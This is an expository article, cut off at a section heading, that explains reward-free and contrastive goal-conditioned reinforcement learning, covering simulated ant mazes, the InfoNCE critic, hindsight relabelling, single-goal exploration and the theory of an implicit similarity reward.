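# Goal-directed behaviour in reinforcement learning without rewards

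## Reinforcement learning without a specified reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually, a designer specifies a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the environment supplies no task reward. The training program instead computes a learning signal from the agent's experience, such as which states the agent reached or how badly it predicted them. Most of this work is done in simulators, with virtual robots, mazes and simple games.

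### An ant in a maze

Many papers use a robot called the ant, which has a torso, four legs and eight hinge joints. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, put it into several mazes as part of JaxGCRL, a set of shared tasks for comparing methods. One is the U-maze, a U-shaped corridor on a five-by-five grid of cells. In the version that *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes, the ant starts every attempt in the same cell and has to reach a goal cell chosen at random from six.

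At each step the agent receives the state, a list of numbers for the positions and speeds of the ant's body, and outputs an action, which for the ant is eight torques, one for each joint. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Each attempt, or episode, lasts up to 1,000 steps. The simulator then resets the ant, putting it back at the start.

Designers usually make the near future count for more than the far future by using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. An event *t* steps ahead has weight γ to the power *t*. Bortkiewicz and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for most methods, so an event 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and an event 500 steps away for less than 1%.

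The same weights give a way to describe where a policy spends its time. The occupancy of a state *s* is

$$p(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p_t(s),$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in *s* after exactly *t* steps, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. There is an easy way to draw a sample from it. Pick a random number of steps (from a geometric distribution, which for γ = 0.99 averages about 100), let the policy run for that long, and look where the ant is. An ant that runs to the far end of the corridor and sits there gives that cell a high occupancy. One that dashes through and carries on gives it very little.

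Many methods in this field use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic scores how well an action in a given state serves the objective. As the ant moves, the program stores its experience in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it to correct the critic, and shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. In the JaxGCRL experiments, 1,024 copies of the simulation run at once, and the buffer keeps up to 10,000 steps from each, about ten million in all.

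A network's depth is its number of layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output. Reinforcement learning has mostly used networks with two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1,024, which is a large part of why reward-free training has attracted new attention.

### What a reward does, and why people get it wrong

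In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, which someone has to specify. For the ant on open ground, the Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of environments, adds a bonus for staying healthy (1 per step by default) to a reward for moving forward, then subtracts penalties for effort and contact forces. The goal-reaching version replaces the reward for moving forward with one for speed towards the goal. In the U-maze, this speed term penalises the first stretch of the correct path if the goal lies at the end of the other arm, because the route there starts by leading away from the goal.

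The leading textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve it. Few designers manage this in practice. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else matches the task, but an untrained ant robot moving at random may never reach the goal, in which case every action earns 0 and it can't learn which are better. So designers add hints to the reward, train the agent, and adjust the hints based on how it behaves. Booth, Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error.

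Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid must keep itself fed, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. For 53% of the rewards that the experts wrote, the best policy differed from what the expert intended. They attribute this partly to the experts' natural habit of rating each situation on its own, as better or worse, whereas the algorithm adds up the ratings over a whole episode. Suppose an expert gives "hungry but not thirsty" the same reward as "fed and not thirsty" because it looks like progress. The agent then does best by standing at the water and drinking until time runs out.

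Automating reward design reduces the labour but does less to ensure that the reward captures what the designer intends. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a team from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it, and revises it. On two tasks that asked a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The team then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable scores, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward rather than in the learning process. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.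 The judgements of naturalness deserve some caution because there were only two raters, both members of the team, but the force measurement did not depend on their judgement.

A reward that works in training can still fail afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, and that optimising the same reward in a new situation, such as on a new type of terrain, may produce behaviour they never wanted.

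### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Researchers use the phrase for three rather different projects, and it is easy to misapply results from one to another.

In the first project, the agent learns to reach states on command. Its policy is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes the commanded goal, a target state, as an extra input. The agent can learn from hindsight because wherever it ends up, its path is a correct example of how to get there, even if the command was to go somewhere else. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which builds on this by training the critic to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random.

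The second project keeps a reward but makes it intrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that the program computes only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Curiosity objectives reward novelty or surprise, and empowerment objectives reward control over what happens next. An ant trained on either objective has no destination. "Reward-free" is a loose label here, since the agent still maximises a number given by a formula that a person chose, although the formula doesn't specify a task.

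Many of these formulas use two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, while a toss of a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A friend who truthfully reports the result of a fair toss gives you one bit of information about it, while a friend who answers at random gives you zero. In symbols, $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$, where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of *Y* and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the entropy that remains once *Z* is known.

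The third meaning comes from theory. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores without a reward and records what it observes. It is then given a reward, possibly one chosen to be difficult, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records without acting in the environment again. The records therefore have to be good enough for any reward.

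For each state and time step in turn, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and runs an existing learner until it has policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of all these policies, uses the recorded steps to estimate how actions lead from state to state, and plans with those estimates. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they could hardly change the total under any reward. The algorithm therefore still uses rewards internally, though they are unrelated to the eventual task.

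Jin and colleagues also calculated how many episodes this requires. With *S* states, *A* actions and an allowed error of ε, the number needed to learn for one known reward grows as $SA/\epsilon^2$, ignoring episode length and logarithmic factors. The number needed to prepare for every reward grows as $S^2A/\epsilon^2$. With a thousand states, that is roughly a thousand times as much experience, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of *S*. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and a fixed episode length, so it does not apply to the ant, whose joint angles vary continuously.

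### What designers still choose

Researchers still make many design choices when they remove the task reward. For an agent that reaches commanded goals, the biggest choice is which goals to command. Bortkiewicz and colleagues draw the maze goals from a list of positions, and they acknowledge that their methods assume a known distribution of goals during training. They also choose which variables define a goal. In the ant maze, a goal specifies only the horizontal position of the torso, so the ant may arrive in any posture and at any speed. When a robot arm has to push a puck, the goal describes only the puck.

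Ant mazes also differ in where the ant starts, how long an episode lasts and how close the ant must get to the goal. JaxGCRL counts the ant as having arrived when it is within 0.5 units of the goal, in episodes of 1,000 steps. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses another ant maze, 24 metres square, with episodes of 500 steps and a goal radius of 2 metres. In its standard form, both the ant and the goal start at random places in the empty space. Random starts reduce the exploration the agent has to do, because a reset can place it in a corridor that it would otherwise have had to find. The Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* offers versions with random goals and either a fixed or a random start, and lets users draw their own maze as a small grid of symbols. Scores from different versions of the ant maze are therefore not comparable.

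Wang and colleagues found that the versions of the physics packages in their simulator also affected how fast their humanoid robot learned and, slightly, its final performance. Deeper networks still did better under both combinations of versions they tested.

A designer who uses intrinsic rewards also makes most of these choices, but replaces the list of goals with a formula and decides which observations it applies to. A curious ant that observes only its own joints will look for novelty in its own movements. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the designer fixes the list of states, the distribution of starting states and the episode length, and chooses the reward only after exploration is over.

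### The reward of 1 near the goal

Wang and colleagues write that they use "a sparse reward setting", in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it is close to the goal. This seems to contradict the idea that the agent learns without a reward.

Contrastive training works without a specified reward in the sense that it never uses the sparse reward, which is 1 when the ant is within 0.5 units of its target. Bortkiewicz and colleagues, whose code Wang and colleagues build on, specify this reward for the baselines, which are older methods that need a reward to learn. Their pseudocode for the contrastive method stores the state, action and next state at each step, but no reward. The sparse reward is also used for evaluation. Its sum over an episode is the time at goal, the number of steps that the ant spends near its target, while the success rate records only whether the ant got there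 at least once. Changing the 0.5-unit radius after training would therefore change the scores but not the policy.

The theory contains a second reward, which also causes confusion. Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward for a goal *g* as $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability density of being at *g* on the next step, then prove that the discounted sum of this reward equals the occupancy of *g*. They use this result to show what a contrastive critic estimates. They state that their method does not estimate the reward and that they use it only for analysis. An implicit reward is a quantity of this kind, which training can be shown to maximise although nobody programmed it in as a reward.

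Popular accounts are also unclear on this point, though less so. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, an article for Princeton's AI laboratory, d'Oleire Uquillas first writes that the learning signal comes from whether the agent achieves the specified goal, then explains that a state the agent reached instead can stand in as the goal. The second description better describes how the method works.

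### Why language models are a different case

The most familiar AI agents today are language models that write code, browse the web and carry out long tasks. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, much of which records people pursuing goals. They then apply reinforcement learning with rewards that they have specified. Some rewards come from a second model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Others come from checking answers, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A coding agent that keeps working on a bug until the tests pass is doing something its developers rewarded, so its behaviour cannot show what would have happened if they had rewarded nothing. The text-prediction stage is also called "self-supervised", like the ant's training, but as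 Bortkiewicz and colleagues note, it learns from a fixed dataset, while a self-supervised reinforcement learner collects its own data.

The evidence has to come from the ants, robot arms and grid worlds instead. The first question is whether capable goal-seeking arises in them when nobody writes a task reward. If it does, the second is what goal the behaviour tends towards. This pursued goal may differ from the commanded goal, which is the one the researcher entered. The third question is how an observer can tell the two apart without a reward total to consult.

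## How contrastive learning teaches an agent to reach goals

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to distinguish pairs of things that belong together from pairs that don't. In computer vision, a matching pair is often two altered copies of one photograph, and the mismatched pairs combine different photographs. CRL, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, matches an action and the state in which the agent took it with a state the agent reached later in the same episode. A network that recognises these pairs well has learned which actions lead to which states, and an agent can use this to choose actions that lead to a given goal.

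### Building a batch

For example, in the U-maze, the program gives the ant a goal, such as the cell at the end of the far arm, and the ant follows its current policy. Early in training, the ant will probably move erratically and finish near where it started, but the program still stores the whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions).

To train the critic, the program picks a state and action $(s_i, a_i)$ from the buffer and then a later state from the same trajectory, $g_i$. The gap between them follows the geometric distribution from the definition of occupancy, so it picks nearer states more often than distant ones. The program repeats this to fill a batch, which in JaxGCRL holds 256 pairs. Without any human labelling, each $g_i$ serves as the positive example for its own state and action and as a negative example for the other 255, most of which come from other trajectories.

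The critic contains two networks. One turns a state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a goal into a list of the same length, $\psi(g)$. The score is either the inner product of the two lists or the negative distance between them:

$$f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(s,a,g)=-\lVert\phi(s,a)-\psi(g)\rVert_2.$$

In both cases a higher score means a better match. Using two networks also saves computation, because all 65,536 scores for a batch of 256 take only 512 passes through them.

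Wang and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign before the distance. Taken literally, their version would train the critic to place an action far from the states it leads to. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also omit the minus sign in their main text but include it in their appendix. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on the codebase from Bortkiewicz and colleagues, so the omission is almost certainly a notation error.

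### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The usual one here, InfoNCE, treats each batch of *N* pairs as a multiple-choice question: given this state and action, which of the *N* candidate states really came later? For pair *i*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the true future. Suppose the critic scores the true future at 2 and two negatives at 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. The probability is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.665, and the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. An untrained critic that scored all three alike would assign the true future a probability of one third, and the loss would be about 1.10.

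Only the gaps between scores matter. Scores of −1, −3 and −2, which a negative distance could produce, give the same 0.665.

JaxGCRL adds the reverse task, identifying which of the *N* state-action pairs came before a given future state. The original version of CRL instead used a yes-or-no question about each pair. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared ten losses and found that the original was among the weakest, with little difference between the variants of InfoNCE.

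### What the score measures

Suppose the critic trains until it can do no better at the multiple-choice question. A state can appear among the candidates because it often follows this particular action, or simply because it is common. If untrained ants pile up in one corner, that corner will appear in most batches, and its presence is weak evidence about any one action. Bayes' rule corrects for this by dividing one frequency by the other. The chance that candidate *g* is the true future is proportional to $p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)$. Here $p(g\mid s,a)$ is the occupancy of *g* after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and $p(g)$ is how often *g* comes up among future states drawn at random from the buffer. (For continuous states, both are probability densities.) The loss uses the exponential of the score, so it is lowest when that exponential matches the ratio:

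$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log p(g\mid s,a)-\log p(g).$$

For a given goal, the action with the higher score is the one more likely to lead to the goal, meaning the one that gives it a higher occupancy. If the goal is the far cell, it might make up 2% of all the future states in the buffer, but 6% of those that follow a step forward and 1% of those that follow a step back. The scores are then log(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 for the step forward and log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69 for the step back. The 2% is the denominator in both, so it doesn't affect which score is higher.

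Scores for different goals cannot be compared this way. A cell that makes up 0.1% of the buffer and 0.3% of the futures after some action also scores 1.10, although the ant is 20 times less likely to be there.

InfoNCE alone doesn't guarantee this ranking. Adding 5 to all three scores in the earlier example, to make 7, 5 and 6, leaves the probability at 0.665. The critic could therefore inflate its scores for one action and not another without increasing its loss, and an actor comparing the two would pick the action with inflated scores. To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. The penalty is 5.8 for the original scores and 54.9 for the inflated ones, so it pulls the scores for every action towards a common baseline. Bortkiewicz and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1 and call it essential, because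 InfoNCE performs much worse without it. In principle, the mirror-image question also helps, since it compares different actions for the same goal.

### Training the actor

The actor receives a state and a goal and outputs an action. Training adjusts it to raise the critic's score for that action:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\,g,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\big[f(s,a,g)\big].$$

The program calculates how a small change in each torque would change the score, then adjusts the actor's weights to raise it. The goals for this step come from the buffer. Eysenbach and colleagues drew them at random, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues got better results with states from later in the same trajectory. The updated actor then goes back into the maze with new commanded goals, and the cycle repeats.

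The critic judges which actions are likely to lead to the goal from a buffer of past episodes in which the program commanded many different goals, so its estimates reflect that mixture of behaviour. Suppose an action takes the ant to a junction where it usually turned left in past episodes. The critic will give that action a low score for a goal on the right, even though an ant commanded to go right could turn right. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020), the forerunner of CRL, also trained a classifier to separate future states from random ones, but its method can estimate where a new policy will lead without collecting new data. CRL gives up that ability for simplicity, and relies on fresh data to correct the critic as the actor improves.

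Eysenbach and colleagues prove that one round of this cycle can't lower the expected occupancy of the goal by more than $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, a perfect critic, and a filter that discards any path whose probability under the commanded goal differs by more than a fraction ε from its probability under the goal reached. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. Occupancy can't exceed 1 when states are finite, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. They also found that the filter can hurt performance and left it out of their main experiments, so the case for CRL rests mostly on its empirical results.

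### Learning from failed attempts

Relabelling means replacing the commanded goal in a stored episode with a state that the agent did reach. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) brought it into deep reinforcement learning and illustrated it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns little from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Relabelling is legitimate because the commanded goal affects which actions the agent picks but not where those actions lead.

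"Hindsight Experience Replay" uses a toy problem to show how much relabelling can help. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a random target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that gets feedback only for an exact match will almost never get any. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

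Hindsight Experience Replay recomputes the reward for the new goal, −1 until the agent gets there and 0 once it has, and gives that reward to an ordinary algorithm. CRL does not compute a reward. Every positive pair is already relabelled, because $g_i$ is wherever the ant later happened to be. Eysenbach and colleagues present their result as roughly a proof that relabelling is a complete learning algorithm, not just an add-on.

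Relabelling can't help if the agent's actions didn't affect what the goal describes. In one JaxGCRL task, a robot arm has to push a puck to a target. A random policy rarely touches the puck, so relabelling usually sets the goal to where the puck already was, and every action counts as a success. Bortkiewicz and colleagues blame this for the poor results of one of their baselines that uses hindsight replay. CRL draws on the same kind of data, and although it did learn something on this task, they list the task among those where exploration is hard.

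### Temporal-difference learning and imitation

CRL learns from futures that the agent recorded, so it is a Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference (TD) methods instead update the critic's estimate at one step using its estimate at the next, $Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$. Their traditional advantage is stitching. If one episode runs from A to B and another from B to C, a TD critic can pass the value of reaching C back through B to A, while CRL never trains on A paired with C. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) introduced a TD version of InfoNCE that was about 1,500 times more data-efficient than the Monte Carlo version in environments small enough to store as a table.

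That figure probably overstates the advantage elsewhere. In continuous environments, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so neither kind of method can join them at a shared state, and both depend on the network treating similar states alike. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this on a grid where an agent carries boxes to targets. In one setting, some boxes were already in place during training, but the agent had to move all of them in the test. Monte Carlo methods often did about as well as TD methods, and network size made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. In another setting, agents trained to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the board were tested on diagonal moves. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even TD methods could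 fail, because an agent partway through a diagonal move can leave the boxes in an arrangement it never saw in training.

Goal-conditioned imitation is even simpler because it has no critic. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) relabels each trajectory with the goal it reached, trains the policy to copy the actions, and repeats. However, the policy also copies the detours. On a large ant maze with a fixed dataset, Eysenbach and colleagues report scores of 32.4 for imitation, 39.6 for a strong TD method and 48.6 for CRL with an added imitation term. The TD method did not use relabelling, so its lower score may have little to do with TD learning. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) starts from imitation and narrows the gap with TD learning by also estimating the probability of reaching the goal and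 maximising it.

### JaxGCRL and cheap experience

Because CRL relies on fresh data, it needs a lot of simulation. Older code ran the simulator on ordinary processors (CPUs), typically with one copy of the robot per thread, then moved the data to a graphics processor (GPU) to train the networks. JaxGCRL, by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, keeps the physics simulation, the replay buffer and the training on one GPU.

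It runs at more than 16,500 steps per second on the ant task, with one round of network updates for every 16 steps of experience. Ten million steps take about ten minutes. The original CRL code, which is up to 22 times slower, would need more than three and a half hours. On most of the benchmark's tasks, training reaches 50 million steps in under an hour. This speed made it practical to repeat an experiment with ten random seeds, and later to train the very deep networks of Wang and colleagues.

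The benchmark has eight environments: a two-jointed arm, a running "cheetah", a puck-pushing arm, a humanoid, and the ant on open ground, in mazes, with a ball and with a movable box. CRL had the highest success rates in most of them, ahead of several standard algorithms with and without hindsight replay, but its scores on the hardest tasks were low. The physics differs slightly from that of the simulator used in earlier work, so the scores aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones.

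### When a goal is not a state

CRL can only pursue a goal that someone can express as a state or part of one. This restriction is often not a problem. One of the tasks in the 2022 experiments asks a robot arm to pick up an object from one bin and place it in another, and the command is a state in which the object is already there. CRL was the only method tested that solved this task from the simulator's state variables. From camera images it succeeded less than half the time, but the other methods made no progress. Eysenbach's lecture *Self-Supervised Agents* (2025) shows a hand-written reward for a pick-and-place task from the same collection. The reward is more than thirty lines long, with separate rules for approaching the object, lifting it, dropping it and putting it down.

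A goal given as a full state can specify more than the task requires. If the task is to put a block in a bin, a full state also specifies where the robot's arm should be, even though any position would do. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead define a goal as any yes-or-no test on a single state, such as whether the block is in the bin, so many different states can satisfy it.

In "carry the cup to the table and never spill", the second half is a condition on the whole journey. Commanding a state with a full cup on the table and a dry floor doesn't capture it, because a robot could spill the water, mop the floor and refill the cup. A designer could add a variable to the state that switches on at the first spill and stays on, then command a state in which it is off. That works for this case, but it requires a spill detector, and the designer has to think of spilling in advance. "Spill as little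 as possible" is harder, because it involves a trade-off between water and time, and no single state specifies how much extra time the robot should take to spill less. "Keep walking in circles" has no state at which the robot has finished.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues say this limitation rules out some applications. They also assume that the agent can observe the full state. When Eysenbach and colleagues attached the camera to a robot's hand, where it couldn't see the puck at the start, the robot succeeded at a pushing task about 35% of the time, compared with 75% with a fixed camera.

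Eysenbach points to contrastive methods that go beyond single goal states and learn from many examples of good outcomes or from ordinary numerical rewards. An estimate of where each action leads is enough to compute the expected total of any reward that depends on the state, by weighting each state's reward by its occupancy, though someone then has to write the reward.

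## Exploration towards a single goal

CRL can learn from any state the agent reaches, so commanded goals matter mainly because they influence where the agent goes. Researchers usually command a range of goals, including easy ones for the agent to practise on before it attempts the hard ones. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) instead commanded the same hard goal in every training episode and supplied no reward, demonstration or intermediate target.

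There were two reasons to expect exploration towards a single goal to fail. Until the agent reaches the goal, the critic's training data contains no examples of that goal following an action, so its scores for the goal are unreliable. The algorithm also has no component that encourages the agent to try anything new.

### Learning to pick up a block

In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, bin-picking, a simulated robot arm has to move a block from one bin to another. They saved copies of the policy at regular intervals during training and watched what each one did. The arm first learned to move its hand to different places, then to push the block, then to lift it, and finally to put it in the other bin. Along the way it also rolled the block between the bins and knocked it out altogether. The moving, pushing and lifting all appeared before the arm had placed the block correctly even once.

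The order is weak evidence of anything clever, because physics dictates most of it. An arm can't push a block before it can move its hand, or lift one before it can close its gripper. It is more surprising that the arm got as far as lifting with no feedback on its progress. Random movement would not have finished the job, as these figures from Liu and colleagues show:

| Task | Successes with random actions | Average episodes to first success with single-goal CRL |
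|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block between bins | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |

Other methods did badly on the same four tasks. CRL trained on a range of human-chosen goals, from easy to hard, had a considerably lower success rate on the hard goal in all four tasks than CRL trained on that goal alone. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that needs a reward, rarely reached the goal. It made little difference whether SAC received a reward of 1 near the goal, the same reward with hindsight relabelling, or a detailed hand-written reward. The hand-written reward rose during training, so SAC was learning to increase it without completing the task. RIS, which trains a second policy to propose halfway points,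 made progress only in the spiral maze. When Liu and colleagues chose an easy goal in that maze, training on one goal and training on several worked equally well.

"Single goal" describes only the episodes that the agent runs. The actor still trains on many different goals from the replay buffer, and success rates fell when Liu and colleagues trained it on the hard goal alone. They also tried replacing the critic's two networks with one network that takes the state, action and goal together. Single-goal training then did worse than training on a range of goals. This suggested that the separate representations, $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(g)$, had something to do with the exploration, but Liu and colleagues could not say what. (They had to cut the batch size from 256 to 32 for this comparison, so it isn't a perfect match for their main experiments.)

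Exploration also slowed down by itself. The object kept reaching new positions until the arm was succeeding reliably, and then the number of positions reached levelled off. Most exploration methods need a hand-tuned schedule for this.

### A StarCraft team with one shared goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to teams. Its main test is a simplified version of combat in the strategy game StarCraft. Every unit on the team runs the same policy but acts on its own observations. The units share a goal specified by a single number, a total enemy health of zero.

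In five standard battles, the team's best win rates during training ranged from 84% to 100%. The competing methods received a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. One of them, MAPPO, reached 36% in the easiest battle, between teams of three marines, and never won any of the other four. Another, IPPO, never won. Nimonkar and colleagues also ran two methods designed for rare rewards, MASER and LAGMA, on one of the battles, and neither got above 1%. The original work on those two methods included bonuses for damaging enemies, so the comparison shows how they perform without those bonuses.

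In the training run that Nimonkar and colleagues illustrate, the units first fled to the edge of the map, where they died. Later they learned to stand still and shoot. By two million steps they had tried several strategies without winning, and by four million they were retreating between shots and focusing their fire on one enemy at a time.

Random variation doesn't seem to be a substitute for contrastive learning. Nimonkar and colleagues added three kinds of variation to MAPPO in one battle, and it still never won. But contrastive learning may not be the only method that works. In a comparison of methods that use relabelling, goal-conditioned imitation scored 0.33 after four million steps and the contrastive method scored 0.18, although by eight million steps the contrastive method led by 0.82 to 0.38. MAPPO also finished ahead of the contrastive method in a five-unit battle with randomised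 positions and unit types, possibly because the randomness helped it explore.

The result also depends on how the method is implemented. Each unit chooses from a short list of actions. The team learned to win when the critic received the policy's probabilities for all of these actions, but never won when the critic received the chosen action instead.

### The implicit reward

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They use the inner-product critic, $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$, and rescale every representation to length one. The inner product of two representations then ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (identical). They call $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$ the similarity of state *s* to the goal. It measures how alike the critic's representations of the two states are,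 which may have little to do with how close the states are in the maze.

Their first theorem needs an assumption about what training does to the critic. It is that the representation of a state and action ends up equal to the average representation of the states that follow:

$$\phi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_f)\big],$$

where $s_f$ is a future state drawn according to its occupancy. The rest is substitution. Put this average into the critic's score and write out the occupancy as a discounted sum:

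$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_f)^\top\psi(g)\big]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\big].$$

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, with similarity to the goal as the reward at each step. An actor that raises the critic's score therefore also maximises the total similarity of the states it will pass through. If one corridor leads to states with a similarity of 0.8 and another to states with a similarity of 0.3, the actor will prefer the first, even if the goal is at the end of the second.

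When the agent has not yet reached the goal, the critic's scores still rank the available actions, and the actor follows that ranking even though the scores are wrong as estimates of how to get there.

Bastankhah and colleagues justify the assumption in two special cases. If no two episodes share any states, training pulls all the representations from one episode to a single point, and the equation holds exactly. If the representations have spread out evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, the average is much shorter than $\phi(s,a)$ but points the same way, so the ranking of actions is unchanged. Neither case fits early exploration very well. Episodes in a small maze constantly overlap, and untrained representations are bunched together, since contrastive training tends to spread them evenly only towards the end. The theorem is therefore least justified in the phase it is supposed to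 explain, so much of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### How failed paths lose their pull

A fixed similarity reward would guide exploration poorly, because the agent would go to the most goal-like place it had found and stay there. The second theorem is about how the critic changes the reward as data come in.

At the start of training, the critic gives nearly every state the same representation, so nearly every state scores as similar to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues model this by writing each representation as $c\,\psi(g)$ plus a random part of its own. With $c = 0.8$, the shared part adds 0.64 to the score of every pair, whether or not the pair belongs together. Since the representations have length one, the gap between true and false pairs can be at most 0.36, compared with 1 when $c = 0$. InfoNCE depends only on the gaps between scores, so the shared part does not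 help lower the loss.

In the proof, each training step leaves the shared part unchanged and makes the distinguishing part longer. Rescaling the representation to length one then shrinks the shared part. If the goal never appears in the data, this continues until *c* reaches zero and every visited state has zero similarity to the goal. The proof assumes large batches, small steps, representations with many dimensions, and a goal representation that stays fixed.

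Without the rescaling, the same calculation would leave *c* unchanged. Liu and colleagues did not rescale their representations, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the version that learned to pick up blocks, though that version's penalty on large scores may have a similar effect.

Together, the two theorems describe an agent that moves toward states with high similarity and lowers their similarity by visiting them without finding the goal. Consider a square maze divided into four rooms, with gaps in the walls between them. The agent starts in the bottom-left room and the goal is in the top-right. At first the similarity is high everywhere, with small random differences, and the agent heads for the nearby states where it is highest. It doesn't find the goal. Its path goes into the replay buffer, the critic trains on it, and the similarity of the bottom-left room drops. The states beyond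 the nearest gap still have high similarity because the agent has never been there, so the actor's best actions now lead through the gap. The same process then repeats in the next room. Training on the new room also lowers the first room's similarity further, because the critic learns to distinguish the two.

Eventually the agent reaches the goal, and the process reverses. The goal is now a true future of the states that led to it, so the critic pulls their representations towards $\psi(g)$. This leaves a trail of high similarity from the start to the goal, which the agent follows in later episodes. Bastankhah and colleagues saw this trail form in their experiments, but they have no theorem for this half of the process and note that they can't guarantee the trail will form.

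Older algorithms were designed to explore in much the same way. R-MAX (2002) treats every untried state as giving the maximum reward, then corrects that estimate by visiting the state. In single-goal CRL, this optimism comes from an untrained critic that doesn't yet distinguish between states.

### Testing the explanation

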